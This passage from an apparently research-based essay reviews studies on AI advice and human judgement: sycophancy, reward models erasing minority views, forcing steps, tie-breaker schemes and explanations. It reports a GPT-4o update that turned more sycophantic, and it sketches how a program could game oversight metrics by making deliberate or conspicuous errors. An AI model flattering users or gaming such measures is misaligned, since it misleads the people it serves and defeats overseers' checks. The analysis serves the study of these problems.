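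Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that a flattering answer can still contain facts and counterarguments the user had overlooked. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, which supports this explanation. Convergence is harder to interpret on questions of preference, where they found no significant difference in its size. People may have chosen more thoughtfully, or they may have given up some of their differences because they all consulted the same adviser. Participants were more confident that they had chosen well for themselves, but this does not settle the question, because people who felt vindicated in their quarrels were also more confident.

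More flattery doesn't always raise approval, either. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The versions differed only in their instructions, and people rated the two sycophantic ones no better than the ordinary one.

The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was accurate 81.9% of the time under repeated challenges on factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. However, when 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, they rated this one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, so the low ratings were not reactions to particular factual corrections. But a developer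 who chose between the versions by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. Those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one, which may be a sensible response to a good objection.

### How one reward erases a minority

When raters disagree about values, correcting for sycophancy doesn't help, because no single answer is the true one. Suppose a council asks which of two families should get its next empty flat, and 60% of raters prefer answer A, the family in worse housing, while 40% prefer answer B, the family that has waited longer.

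The reward model fits these choices with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. We can still recover the 60/40 split from this gap. Training then multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table gives the share of answers that would be A for a neutral starting model and for one that already leans towards A.

| Penalty weight β | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 80% of the time |
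|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 100% |

With β at 1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds of A over B rise to 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. If thousands of residents ask the chatbot who should get the flat, nearly all will be told A, and few will learn that two in five raters preferred B.

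Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that this kind of training is unbiased only when the starting model is neutral and β is 1. Language models are rarely neutral to begin with. When Xiao and colleagues tested two starting models on pairs of answers, the models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, possibly because every extra word makes an answer less probable. Two answers of different lengths can therefore have very different probabilities regardless of content.

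A user who knows that a model favours one view might still ask it to argue for another. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models can still do this after being trained towards one view. They trained models from three families on everyday dilemmas, always towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. With more training, they also chose it when the prompt described the opposite principle and told them to follow it. In free-form answers, the ability to argue the other side lasted longer, but it declined too.

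Most of these failures occurred because the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the principle in the prompt. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability and left the model's default view mostly in place. The experiment deliberately used a one-sided signal, whereas companies combine many objectives, so it doesn't show how far any commercial model has lost this ability. It does suggest that developers could give a model a default view without making it useless to people who hold a different one.

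### Training a model to match the split

The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sorts proposals for changing training to preserve disagreement into three groups. Some limit how strongly training optimises for a single reward, some let one reward model represent differences between people, and others train several reward models.

Xiao and colleagues keep a single reward but replace the penalty for distance from the starting model with a bonus for variety, so they maximise the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 60/40 in the flat example wherever the model started.

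Applying the bonus directly made one small model produce gibberish, because the bonus spreads probability over every possible string of words and almost all of them are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. On their two small models, the restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

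Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a set of them. For any two answers, the share of functions that prefer one should match the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, for example, three functions out of five should too. Each function would produce its own trained model. The method learns the set from raters' comparisons alone, without knowing who the raters are or which groups they belong to. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also use only comparisons, from which they estimate the possible mixes of opinion in the population. They then build a model whose answers are in proportion to those opinions. Adjusting a setting gradually moves the model from proportional answers towards always giving the option that beats every other in pairwise votes.

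Developers can also choose how a model's answers should be split between views. Dierking and colleagues maximise the reward while keeping the model's views close to a chosen distribution. Another language model judges which view each answer expresses. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value while moving the model's views on another value closer to the target.

Telling the model what the split should be isn't enough. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small language model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it put a probability of 67.8% on heads. The model could usually describe such distributions correctly even when it failed to sample from them.

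Their solution generates a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each by whether its outcome is too rare or too common among the others:

score = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 60% A and 40% B, and a group of ten contains nine As and one B. Each A scores 2 × (0.6 − 8/9), or about −0.58, and the B scores 2 × (0.4 − 0), or 0.8, so training makes B more frequent. If the whole group shared a single score, the model would learn nothing, because the training method subtracts the group's average from each score, which would leave zero. After training, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, a large improvement but still eight times too high. The model's median error was 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, for kinds of distribution that were not in its training.

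A model can also match the overall split of opinion while making large errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, one of which prefers A by 80 to 20 and the other B by 80 to 20. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match the overall 50/50 split exactly.

Wu and Bodhwani's survey distinguishes matching the split from covering the range of views people hold and from following a particular view on request. Covering the range seems more useful for an individual's judgement. A resident who asks a perfectly matched model about the flat gets one answer, with a 40% chance that it is B, and she may not learn from it that the matter is disputed. She would learn this from an answer that explained both priorities.

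All of these methods also depend on someone deciding which questions are contested. Comparison data doesn't separate a difference in values from a widespread mistake. If 40% of raters thought an appeal deadline was later than it is, a matched model would tell 40% of claimants to file too late. Fitting a separate reward to each user doesn't remove the problem, because a user's ratings may reflect the same mistake, and a model trained on them could become better at flattering that user.

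### Rewarding the person's performance

Developers could instead score a system by how well the person does. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to choose what kind of help to give, such as an explanation without a recommendation or advice only on request. They first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help with decisions about prescribing exercise. From those records, the program estimated which kind would lead to the most reward, given factors such as how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed demanding thought.

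Researchers trained some versions of an AI system to maximise the accuracy of people's decisions, and others to maximise learning, measured by how accurately people answered questions afterwards. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the versions trained for accuracy consistently improved decision accuracy. The version trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who got less enjoyment from demanding thought.

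Buçinca and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the program got a signal about accuracy from every decision but about learning only from the later questions, so it had much less data on learning. Second, none of the available kinds of help taught people reliably, so the program had no good option to choose. Changing the training objective can lead a system to choose the best available method, but it can't supply a teaching method that designers have not yet found.

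An assistant's best choice is sometimes to give no advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a user who pays less attention to an assistant each time it gives advice they didn't need. In the main simulation, each unnecessary piece of advice cuts the chance that the user follows the next one by 30%, so after five, a user who started out fully attentive would follow the sixth only 17% of the time. A program that planned ahead gave advice on unfamiliar tasks but not on familiar ones. Its simulated users made 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

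This objective protects the user's attention to the machine rather than their own judgement. Steyvers and Mayer assume that the advice is never wrong, so attending to it always helps, and their simulated users neither gain nor lose skill. When they reduced users' unaided accuracy on familiar tasks from 100% to 80%, the best policy was to advise every time. A system trained only to maximise correct decisions will withhold advice from somebody who needs no help, but nothing in its objective rewards letting a learner struggle.

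### Written principles

Developers can also train a model by replacing some human ratings with judgements about whether its answers follow a written document. Shapira and colleagues see this as a way to avoid inheriting raters' bias towards agreement. In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models to give reasons for the behaviour it wants, where it had previously listed separate principles. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. It also treats a user's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that person values.

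Following a person's instructions can conflict with supporting their own reasoning. If a trainee caseworker asks for the answer to a practice file, supplying it respects her choice but gives her no practice at deciding. A hint may help her learn but annoy her. Someone has to decide which response counts as supporting her agency before anyone can test whether a model gives that support.

For that reason, it is difficult to test whether models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against earlier documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One model wrote test prompts for each statement in the documents, the audited model answered them, and other models judged the answers. When each company's own models did the judging, Anthropic's models complied with its document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored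 lower on avoiding political manipulation, one of the statements most relevant to users' own reasoning.

Some of the low scores were errors by the judges. One OpenAI rule required models to give only general advice in emergencies, and the judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Training models on those judgements would have taught them to withhold life-saving instructions.

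Training rewards can also push a model away from the behaviour its developers set out in a document. Ahmed and colleagues report that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

### A measurable target for the user's own judgement

To train a system to support people's judgement, developers would need a way to score how well it does so. Asking users isn't reliable. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair, even though it was only echoing their views.

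A benefit office could instead reward its program when caseworkers override about 10% of its marks, as a sign that they are still thinking. But if the program were right on 95 files out of 100 and caseworkers caught every error, it could reach the target by marking five more files wrongly, and the office would be rewarding mistakes.

Sensitivity to the quality of advice is a better measure, because caseworkers can't raise it just by accepting or rejecting more advice. But a program could raise it by making its errors obvious. If every wrong mark came with an absurd reason, caseworkers would reject nearly all of them, and the score would rise without any improvement in their judgement. Someone independent of the program would have to choose the errors and make them as plausible as real ones.

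Another candidate is empowerment, the range of outcomes a person can still bring about. In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the person's choices can reliably produce. If the program closes every suspicious claim automatically, the caseworker can produce only one outcome and her empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. If she can approve the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Rewarding empowerment would discourage a program from taking decisions away from her. But empowerment depends only on the outcomes available to her, so a caseworker who always accepts the program's suggestion has as much of it as one who reads the file.

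Buçinca and colleagues measure how accurately people answer afterwards without help, which is harder to fake. A program could still raise their scores by drilling them on the kinds of question in the test. The measure also requires correct answers, which exist for fraud but not for who should get the flat. For decisions like the flat, an office might test whether people can give the best case against their own conclusion, although a program could supply that case for them to memorise.

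Any of these measures can also stop working once people adapt to the system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes this general problem through a hypothetical case in which radiologists train with an AI's annotations and gradually lose the ability to see what it misses. The radiologists confirm its suggestions, the AI learns from the confirmations, and rising agreement looks like success. Similarly, a program that taught caseworkers well when the office bought it might teach them little two years later, once they had learned to guess its answer from its hints. To notice the change, the office would have to keep testing how caseworkers judge files without having seen the program's mark.

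## Recording the human judgement before the machine's is seen

If an office asks its caseworkers to record a decision before the program's mark appears, it has an unaided judgement on every file, and each caseworker already has her own answer when she sees the program's. When the two answers differ, someone still has to choose between them. Most systems let the caseworker keep her answer or change it. Berger and colleagues propose giving that choice to a second person.

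### Forcing steps

Asking for an answer first is one kind of forcing step. Others delay the advice or hide it until the person asks for it. Doctors used similar steps, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they pause before settling on a diagnosis, before anyone applied them to AI. The idea is that people make most decisions quickly and by habit, and analyse a case slowly only when something interrupts them.

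Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these devices to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation, and instead decide whether to follow the machine from a general impression of it. An explanation wouldn't help such people much, because they might take it as a sign that the machine is competent.

To test this, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing from lists of about ten. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs and suggested replacing the wrong one in the rest. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a forcing step, in which they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds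 for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the steps reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

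If we treat those figures as rates of accepting right and wrong advice, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the threshold from about −0.5 to −0.2. People became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, and also more reluctant to take any. On these figures, a forcing step raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. That break-even point is approximate because the overall averages are rounded, and it assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

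The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). Across all participants, trust and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly. But among the half who most enjoy effortful thinking, both ratings were lower with a forcing step. That half also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that got both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%, while the other half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

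People also handled wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least. A developer who chose designs by user ratings would therefore tend to drop the forcing steps, just as one who chose by satisfaction would have rejected Naveed and Fain's most accurate chatbot. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

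### Later tests

Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Doing both was no improvement and may have made things worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions more helpful. Because the AI framed the task before participants had to think about it, the experiment tests how well people examine a plan and provides little evidence about the value of forming a view first.

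*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on higher-stakes decisions, in which Vejandla and colleagues had 373 people judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI recommendations. None of the three forcing steps they tried reduced the influence of the bias, and the steps did particularly badly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

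An earlier experiment on similar decisions suggests that the recommendation itself is part of the problem. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations swayed people's choices, but people kept to their own judgement when the AI only flagged a feature of the call.

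Forcing steps may also fail because they give people time to think but no new knowledge. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that doctors' errors come from gaps in knowledge about as often as from biased thinking, and that efforts to correct bias alone have had inconsistent results. Most people can work out which food on a plate has the most carbohydrate if they look again, but a second look at a short summary of a phone call may leave them as unsure as before, and they may well rely on the AI.

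Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. The experiment gave no sign that requiring a reply helped, though with about 30 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest effect.

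Making people do some of the work isn't always the best way to get them to check an AI's answers, either. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which the AI left part of its explanation for the user to work out. This reduced overreliance on wrong answers about shortest paths and spelling, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that showing the complete solution reduced it further, presumably because a complete solution is easier to check.

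### Clinging to the first answer

Answering first also has a risk, because people may then defend their answer, as they mostly did in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If people accept advice only when they already agree with it, the advice can't correct their mistakes.

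Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure in which an accountant records her own estimate before she sees the language model's output, with links to its sources. She then checks the evidence and writes a conclusion that says which advice she accepted and rejected. Huang and colleagues warn that an initial mistake can anchor her later judgement, and that compulsory checks can harden a mistaken view or become a formality. They haven't yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement.

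We can estimate what clinging costs. Suppose a caseworker is right 70% of the time, the program is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. With advice, she ends up right in three situations. Either both were right, or she was right and rejected the program's wrong mark, or she was wrong and accepted its right one. If pH is her accuracy, pA is the program's, HR is how often she takes right advice that contradicts her and FAR is how often she takes wrong advice that contradicts her, then

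accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pA·HR

With Berger and colleagues' pooled rates of 0.34 for HR and 0.20 for FAR, this gives 0.560 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 0.754. That is five points better than she would do alone and five points worse than the program would.

People who see the advice first tend to accept too much of it, as they did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the recommendation. That favours answering first, but the size of the benefit must depend on how much better the machine is than the person, because people lose more accuracy by keeping their own answers when the machine is better.

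### Reading medical images

Radiologists face the same question of order, because software can show its findings alongside an image or only after the radiologist has finished. The best-known evidence on how wrong suggestions affect them is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

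| Radiologists | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misgraded most images when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on these readings. The gap between the results with right and wrong suggestions also includes any help the radiologists got from the right ones. The comparison doesn't show whether radiologists would have resisted wrong suggestions better if they had graded each image before seeing them.

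Software can also mislead by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A radiologist who read the image before seeing the AI's output would keep her unaided chance of spotting such a cancer, although she might still drop the finding after seeing that the software had marked nothing.

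A warning in a training course seems unlikely to solve this. In one trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. Since every doctor had the training, the trial didn't measure how much it helped. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the same wrong advice came from a human expert as from an AI. A senior colleague's opinion, given too early, may therefore do as much harm as a program's.

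The MASAI trial in Sweden, the largest in this field, gives a more favourable picture of AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. So even if wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in the laboratory, a programme that uses an accurate system can still find more cancers overall. However, MASAI compared screening with and without AI, so it does not show whether the order of reading matters.

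Patients may care about the order too. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. When the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis and the images at the same time, participants trusted the decision less than when the AI only highlighted features of the images. When the doctor examined the images first, the difference disappeared. Participants were about equally willing to follow the doctor's advice in each case. The experiment measured trust in imagined consultations and doesn't show which order leads to better diagnoses.

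### Giving disagreements to a second person

The tie-breaker scheme removes the step people do badly, which is deciding whether to believe the machine, so they only need to be good at judging claims. A person and the machine each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and decides it. When there are only two possible answers, this is a majority vote of three in which the third vote is taken only if the first two differ.

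Berger and colleagues simulated the scheme on the ten datasets described earlier. They took answers that people had given without advice, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and worked out what the scheme would have decided. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases. The scheme was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data.

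The scheme takes extra work. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% of cases when experienced endoscopists identified growths in colonoscopy videos, 22% for book reviews and 49% when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

The accuracy of the scheme follows from two numbers, if we assume that everybody's errors are independent and that both people are equally accurate. When the machine is right, the scheme fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pH)². When the machine is wrong, both people have to be right, which has probability pH². Weighting the two by how often the machine is right and wrong gives

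accuracy = pA[1 − (1 − pH)²] + (1 − pA)pH²

For people who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.826. The scheme beats the machine alone by 2.6 points and the caseworker who took advice in the previous example by about 7 points. To match it, she would have to take right advice 64% of the time instead of 34%, without taking more bad advice. In an office with 200 files, about 76 would need a second reading.

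### When the scheme beats the machine

The scheme is more accurate than one person working alone whenever the machine is right more than half the time (pA > 0.5), because the difference in accuracy is pH(1 − pH)(2pA − 1).

Beating the machine is harder. The scheme corrects the machine when the machine is wrong and both people are right, and it spoils a right answer when both people are wrong. It comes out ahead if the first happens more often:

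(1 − pA)pH² > pA(1 − pH)²

Dividing both sides by (1 − pA)(1 − pH)² turns this into a comparison of odds:

[pH/(1 − pH)]² > pA/(1 − pA)

The scheme does better than the machine alone only if the square of the human odds of being right exceeds the machine's odds. People who are right 70% of the time have odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the square of that is 5.44. A machine with odds of 5.44 to 1 is right about 84.5% of the time, so the scheme does worse than the machine alone if the machine is more accurate than that.

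| Accuracy of each person | Machine accuracy above which the scheme loses to the machine |
|---|---|
| 55% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

Good judges can improve the results of even a very accurate machine, but poor ones soon make them worse. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula puts the scheme's accuracy there at about 69.5%, far below the AI alone. In three versions of that experiment, people who saw the AI's answer with its accuracy rate or other supporting information also did better than the scheme.

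An office can raise the limit by choosing accurate tie-breakers. If the first person has accuracy p1, the machine pA and the tie-breaker p2, the scheme's accuracy is p1·pA plus p2 times the share of cases that need a tie-break. With the first person at 70% and the machine at 80%, a tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time raises the result to 90.2%, and one who is right 60% of the time lowers it to 78.8%, which is worse than the machine alone. Berger and colleagues similarly found that the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over advice-taking when one of the most accurate people broke the ties, but that everybody did worse than with advice when one of the least accurate did. They suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

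Machines are improving faster than caseworkers are. If the benefit program reached 95% and caseworkers stayed at 70%, the scheme would be right about 89% of the time. An office that kept it would give up six points of accuracy for other things, such as decisions that a person has approved and staff who keep practising on real files. That may be reasonable, but the office would have to defend it on those grounds.

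### Errors that people and machines share

The formula is too optimistic, because people and machines tend to find the same cases difficult. Berger and colleagues' pooled figures give a rough count for every 100 cases. The AI was right in 77. In 21 of those it contradicted a person who was wrong, and in the other 56 both were right. Of the 23 cases the AI got wrong, it contradicted a person who was right in 13, and both were wrong in 10. The table applies the pooled rates for each way of settling disagreements.

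| Case | Number out of 100 | Right in the end with advice | Right in the end with the tie-breaker scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

The scheme beats advice-taking by about four points, in line with the published result, but only equals the AI alone. If people are right 69% of the time, the AI is right 77% of the time, and their errors are independent, the scheme should be right about 80.5% of the time. Shared errors therefore seem to lower its accuracy by more than three points, which removes its whole expected advantage over the AI. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so the result for any one office could be better or worse.

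Tie-breakers often shared the AI's errors. They rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, whereas independent judges of average accuracy would have done so 69% of the time. The scheme also never called a tie-breaker in the 10 cases where the first person and the AI were both wrong. On these figures, about 15% of the agreed answers were wrong, yet the office would naturally take agreement as a sign that a file needs no more attention.

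A program that screens benefit claims is especially likely to make the same errors as its users if it was trained on their past decisions. Suppose caseworkers have long treated irregular working hours as suspicious, and the office trained the program on the files they marked as fraud. The program and the caseworker would then flag the same honest shift workers, and because they agreed, nobody would review those claims. The office could send a random sample of the files on which they agree to someone who looks for new evidence, for instance by asking the employer for the rota, since another reader with the same habits and the same file would probably make the same mistake.

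Shared evidence also causes trouble when one person combines her own view with the machine's. Suppose a caseworker puts the odds of fraud at 1 to 5 for a certain kind of claim. She finds a large cash deposit, which is three times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, so the odds become 3 to 5, or a probability of 37.5%. Then the program marks the file as suspicious because of the same deposit. If she treats the mark as new evidence and triples the odds again, she arrives at 9 to 5, or 64%, and calls an honest claimant a fraud because she counted one deposit twice. If she recorded her reasons before seeing the mark, she would have a chance to notice the overlap, provided the program also gave its reasons.

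In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) mathematically model the consequences of this mistake when a person and an AI draw on shared evidence. If their evidence hardly overlaps, the AI's advice helps even people who double-count. With moderate overlap, the advice makes their decisions worse unless the AI is capable enough. With high overlap, giving people the AI's advice is never the best arrangement, and the office should leave the decision to either the person or the AI. Under the tie-breaker scheme, nobody sees another's answer, so nobody double-counts, but the vote still treats the three opinions as though each rested on its own evidence.

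### The cost in dissent

The tie-breaker scheme is more accurate than advice-taking largely because tie-breakers side with the AI more often. When the AI contradicted the first person and was right, tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. When it was wrong, tie-breakers rejected it 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who initially disagreed with its advice. In the 100 cases counted above, tie-breaking therefore gives 6 correct rejections of the AI and advice-taking gives 10. In another 7 cases under tie-breaking, the AI and a colleague, both wrong, outvote a first person who was right.

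The two groups had different tasks, which explains much of the gap. The people who rejected 80% of the wrong advice had already found the right answer and only had to keep it. The tie-breakers had to find it from scratch, on cases a machine had already got wrong. People in the first group also mostly kept their answers when those were wrong, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that they could recognise a bad recommendation.

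The scheme records dissent better than advice-taking does. Every disagreement between a caseworker and the program goes on file before either can influence the other, and a colleague has to consider it. With advice-taking, a caseworker who drops her objection when she sees the program's mark may leave no trace of it. But under the scheme the colleague, as tie-breaker, has the power to overrule the program, and the caseworker no longer does. If she found evidence that the tie-breaker missed, the office should let her say so before the decision becomes final, even though an argument between the two would end their independence.

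Live tie-breakers may also behave differently from the recorded ones. In Berger and colleagues' simulation, the tie-breaker was another person judging the case unaided, whereas a tie-breaker in an office knows that the file is in dispute. If she can also see which answer came from the program, she must again decide whether to believe it, which the scheme was meant to avoid. To prevent this, the office would have to hide both answers until she had recorded hers.

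AI advice given before a person decides can also raise accuracy, as long as it doesn't name a single answer. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires, in which an AI could remove the moves it rated worst and leave the player to choose from the rest. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it, and more than 2% higher than the AI playing alone. They did not have to work out when to trust the AI, but they could not choose a move it had removed, even if they had good reason to. If a benefit program worked this way and removed "approve", a caseworker could not approve an honest claimant, even if the file supported the claim.

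## Explanations, and evidence in place of a verdict

A caseworker who sees only the word "suspicious" on a file can't tell whether the program flagged it because of hidden earnings or a typing error. Designers have therefore added explanations to machine advice, expecting that wrong answers would often come with weak reasons and that people would notice. In many experiments, however, explanations have mainly made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Some researchers blame the recommendation itself and propose showing people the evidence without a verdict.

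### What an explanation can show

| Kind of explanation | What the caseworker might see beside the mark |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | A £2,000 cash deposit, shaded on the bank statement |
| Written reason | A sentence about income in March exceeding the amount declared |
| Source | A link to the March statement |
| Confidence | An estimate that the mark has an 80% chance of being right |
| Counterfactual | A note that the program would have cleared the file without the deposit |

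Each kind gives her a different way to catch an error. A highlight may show that the program reacted to something irrelevant, and a low confidence figure helps her choose which files to check more closely. A counterfactual shows when the answer depends on a single doubtful item, and a source lets her read the original.

One way to produce a highlight is to delete each feature in turn and record how far the program's estimate moves. Suppose the program estimates an 80% chance of fraud. The estimate falls to 35% without the deposit and to 72% without the irregular working hours, so the deposit scores 45 points and the hours score 8. This method can miss features that overlap. If either of two deposits would trigger the mark on its own, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

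Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the program reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they set out to do. A program could flag a file because of the claimant's postcode but give a sensible reason about a deposit. That explanation would be plausible but not faithful. Language models can easily produce such explanations, because the reasons they write are arguments for the answer and may not describe how they reached it. Many users don't know this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its reasons were an at least partly accurate account of how it had worked.

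### How a reason helps a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style factual questions. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong, and could agree or disagree.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
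|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

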